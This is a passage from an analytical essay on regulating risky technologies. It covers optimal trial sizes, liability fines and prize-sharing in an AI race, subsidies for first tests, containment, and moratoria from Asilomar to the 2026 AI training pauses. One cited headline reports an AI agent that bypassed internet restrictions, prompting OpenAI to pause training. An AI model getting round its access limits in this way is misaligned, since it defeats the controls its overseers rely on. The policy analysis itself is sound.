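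The best size for the trial balances the value of the results against the harm to the people in it. Suppose the chance of producing useful information rises with the square root of the number of users, reaching certainty when the trial includes 10% of the population. If the expected later gain per person is a tenth of the expected loss per trial user, Guerreiro and colleagues' formula gives a trial on 2.5% of the population, which has a 50% chance of producing useful information. A developer who thinks the ratio of gain to loss is twice as high would want to include the full 10%.

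The rule depends on strong assumptions. One is that the harm from a trial is proportional to the number of users, which would not be true of an engineered virus. If a release cannot be reversed, a trial has no value in the model, and the regulator can only allow or forbid the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues also use the regulator's beliefs to define the social optimum, so the rule cannot correct a regulator who is too pessimistic.

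*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits while deciding whether to continue. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever form the learning takes. That rule resembles a sandbox, in which the developer can do additional research untaxed up to a fixed quota but cannot go beyond it. The absence of a tax makes the developer's choices as responsive as possible to what it learns, and the quota limits how far it can go if it ignores bad news.

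### Liability and shared prizes

In the AI race Tan describes, rivals deploy a dangerous technology early because each expects the other to deploy it anyway. To change their incentives, Tan proposes making the leader liable for a catastrophe or making the winner share the prize. The table applies his payoff formulas to the earlier example, in which deployment costs 1, a catastrophe has probability 0.2 and does 10 in damage to each of the two players, and the follower gets nothing.

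| Rule | Rivals deploy if the technology is worth more than |
|---|---|
| No rule | 1.25 |
| The leader pays a fine of 10 after a catastrophe | 3.75 |
| The leader pays a fine of 20 after a catastrophe | 6.25 |
| The leader pays damages of 10 to its rival | 6.25 |
| A successful leader gives its rival 40% of the prize | 6.25 |

The planner's threshold is also 6.25. A fine of twice the damage to one player achieves it, which is the amount of liability Tan recommends. If the money goes to the rival instead, half as much is enough, because the payment also makes waiting more attractive. A fine above 20 would delay deployment past the point the planner would choose.

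Tan argues that liability would deter developers before a catastrophe, even though courts could not enforce it after human extinction. A developer cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be limited or total, and both have the same cause, so fear of having to pay for smaller disasters should also make larger ones less likely.

This is true, but the deterrent weakens quickly as catastrophes that leave survivors become rarer. If nine out of ten catastrophes left nobody to collect the fine, a fine of 20 would have the same effect as a fine of 2 that was always collected, and rivals would deploy at 1.75. Restoring the planner's threshold would take a fine of 200, which a company may be unable to pay even after a disaster with survivors. Guerreiro and colleagues find that their rule of testing and approval still works when a developer cannot pay more than it earns from sales, but liability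 for actual harm does not. They also mention compulsory insurance, though major insurers have recently tried to exclude harm caused by AI from their corporate policies.

Sharing the prize avoids the problem of collecting payment after ruin, because the winner pays only if the technology turns out to be safe. The required share rises with the damage to each player, from 40% when the damage is 10 to 49% when it is 100, but never exceeds half. However, if AGI gave its owner as much power as Tan expects, the loser could hardly make the winner pay. Sharing is more credible when rivals hold stakes in each other's projects from the start, or when a court would still have authority over the winner.

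### Getting the first test done

Caps and fines can stop players from using a technology, but they give no one a reason to run a test that would benefit others. When players delay because of free-riding, a small payment may be enough. In the earlier example with two laboratories, a belief of 0.45 and δ = 0.5, each laboratory gains slightly by letting the other test first. A payment of 0.006 (3% of the technology's benefit) for testing now would make both start immediately. Excluding the payments, which are only transfers, their combined expected payoff would be 0.014 higher than if one waited.

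The government has to pay more when later generations get most of the benefit. Suppose each generation bears only its own losses, the belief that the technology is dangerous is 0.75, and δ = 0.9. A planner would want the technology tested because the expected gain over all generations is 0.09, but the first generation would expect to lose 0.175. The government would have to pay that amount for the first test, 0.10 for the second and 0.014 for the third. After three tests without an accident, the belief would fall to 0.27, and people would use the technology without payment.

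The payment should be for a test of a certain size with published results, because a subsidy for every use would encourage optimistic developers to expand too far. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a large enough subsidy for developers who choose exactly the right trial size would work as well as their cap. Their model excludes developers who are more pessimistic than the regulator, but a payment might also persuade those developers to run a larger trial, which a cap would not do.

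In the two-laboratory example, both laboratories do better when results are shared than when they are secret, even though sharing encourages free-riding. If results were secret, each could expect only 0.040, the value of testing alone. Sharing gives even the laboratory that goes first more than that, because it learns from the other's later trials. A rule that requires laboratories to publish both their accidents and their accident-free trials is therefore worthwhile here even without a subsidy, though a subsidy would get both to start at once.

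Containing a trial reduces the harm it can do. In the earlier example, four periods of research precede use, the catastrophe is terminal, and the starting belief is 0.40. If the research consists of contained trials, and accidents that escape cause the catastrophe, the plan is still worthwhile as long as fewer than about 18% of accidents escape. Even imperfect containment can therefore make it worthwhile to test a technology that nobody should use straight away.

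The people who run a trial may not know how well their containment works. They may also count only their own share of the damage, and so accept a higher chance of escape than a planner would. Regulators can reasonably support small trials while requiring someone other than the developer to judge the containment.

### Three moratoria

A moratorium bars everyone from using a technology for a time. It prevents over-use only if people comply, and its value depends on what they learn while they wait. In the example of research before use, which starts at a belief of 0.40, a pause of four periods was worth 0.64 because research exposed half of the remaining dangerous technologies each period. If research exposes only a tenth of them each period, the best pause lasts 17 periods and is worth 0.10. If it exposes none, a user at that belief should never start.

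In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. No inspectors checked that laboratories complied. But few groups could do the work, they mostly knew each other, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have revealed it by publishing the results.

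At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments, with stricter containment for those that seemed riskier. One form of containment was to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists had learned little during the pause about whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, but they had used the time to agree on safer ways to find out, which made the later experiments closer to contained trials.

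The American pause on gain-of-function research began in October 2014 and lasted more than three years. The government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. It could check compliance through grant applications and progress reports, but it could not check privately funded or foreign laboratories this way. The July 2026 policy relies on federal funding in the same way.

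During the pause, the government commissioned an assessment of the risks and benefits and consulted a panel of experts. In December 2017, it lifted the pause and introduced a case-by-case review of proposed experiments. The assessment could draw on past laboratory accidents and models of how a virus might spread, but not on new experiments of the kind being assessed. The government mainly gained a procedure for making decisions. That can be valuable even if nobody's belief about the danger changes, but it is a modest gain for three years of delay if the research was as useful as its supporters claimed.

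The AI pauses of 2026 began with individual companies. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Its rivals had not committed to pausing at the same time, and outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of what it had paused.

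Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden progress makes it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal such progress sooner. According to *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026), Anthropic committed in September to allowing such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. How much this helps depends on what the evaluators can see and whether they can report it to rival firms.

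Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, described it as self-policing. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know how fast the company is moving. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

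It is also unclear how much researchers would learn during an AI pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe an argument that its advocates often make. Safety researchers may need to study more capable systems, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and future systems may help with safety research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow the safety research that a pause is meant to allow. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. If safety progress stopped whenever firms paused, a firm already beyond the safety threshold could wait forever without becoming any safer. The case for a pause is therefore stronger if researchers still have many questions they can answer with existing systems.
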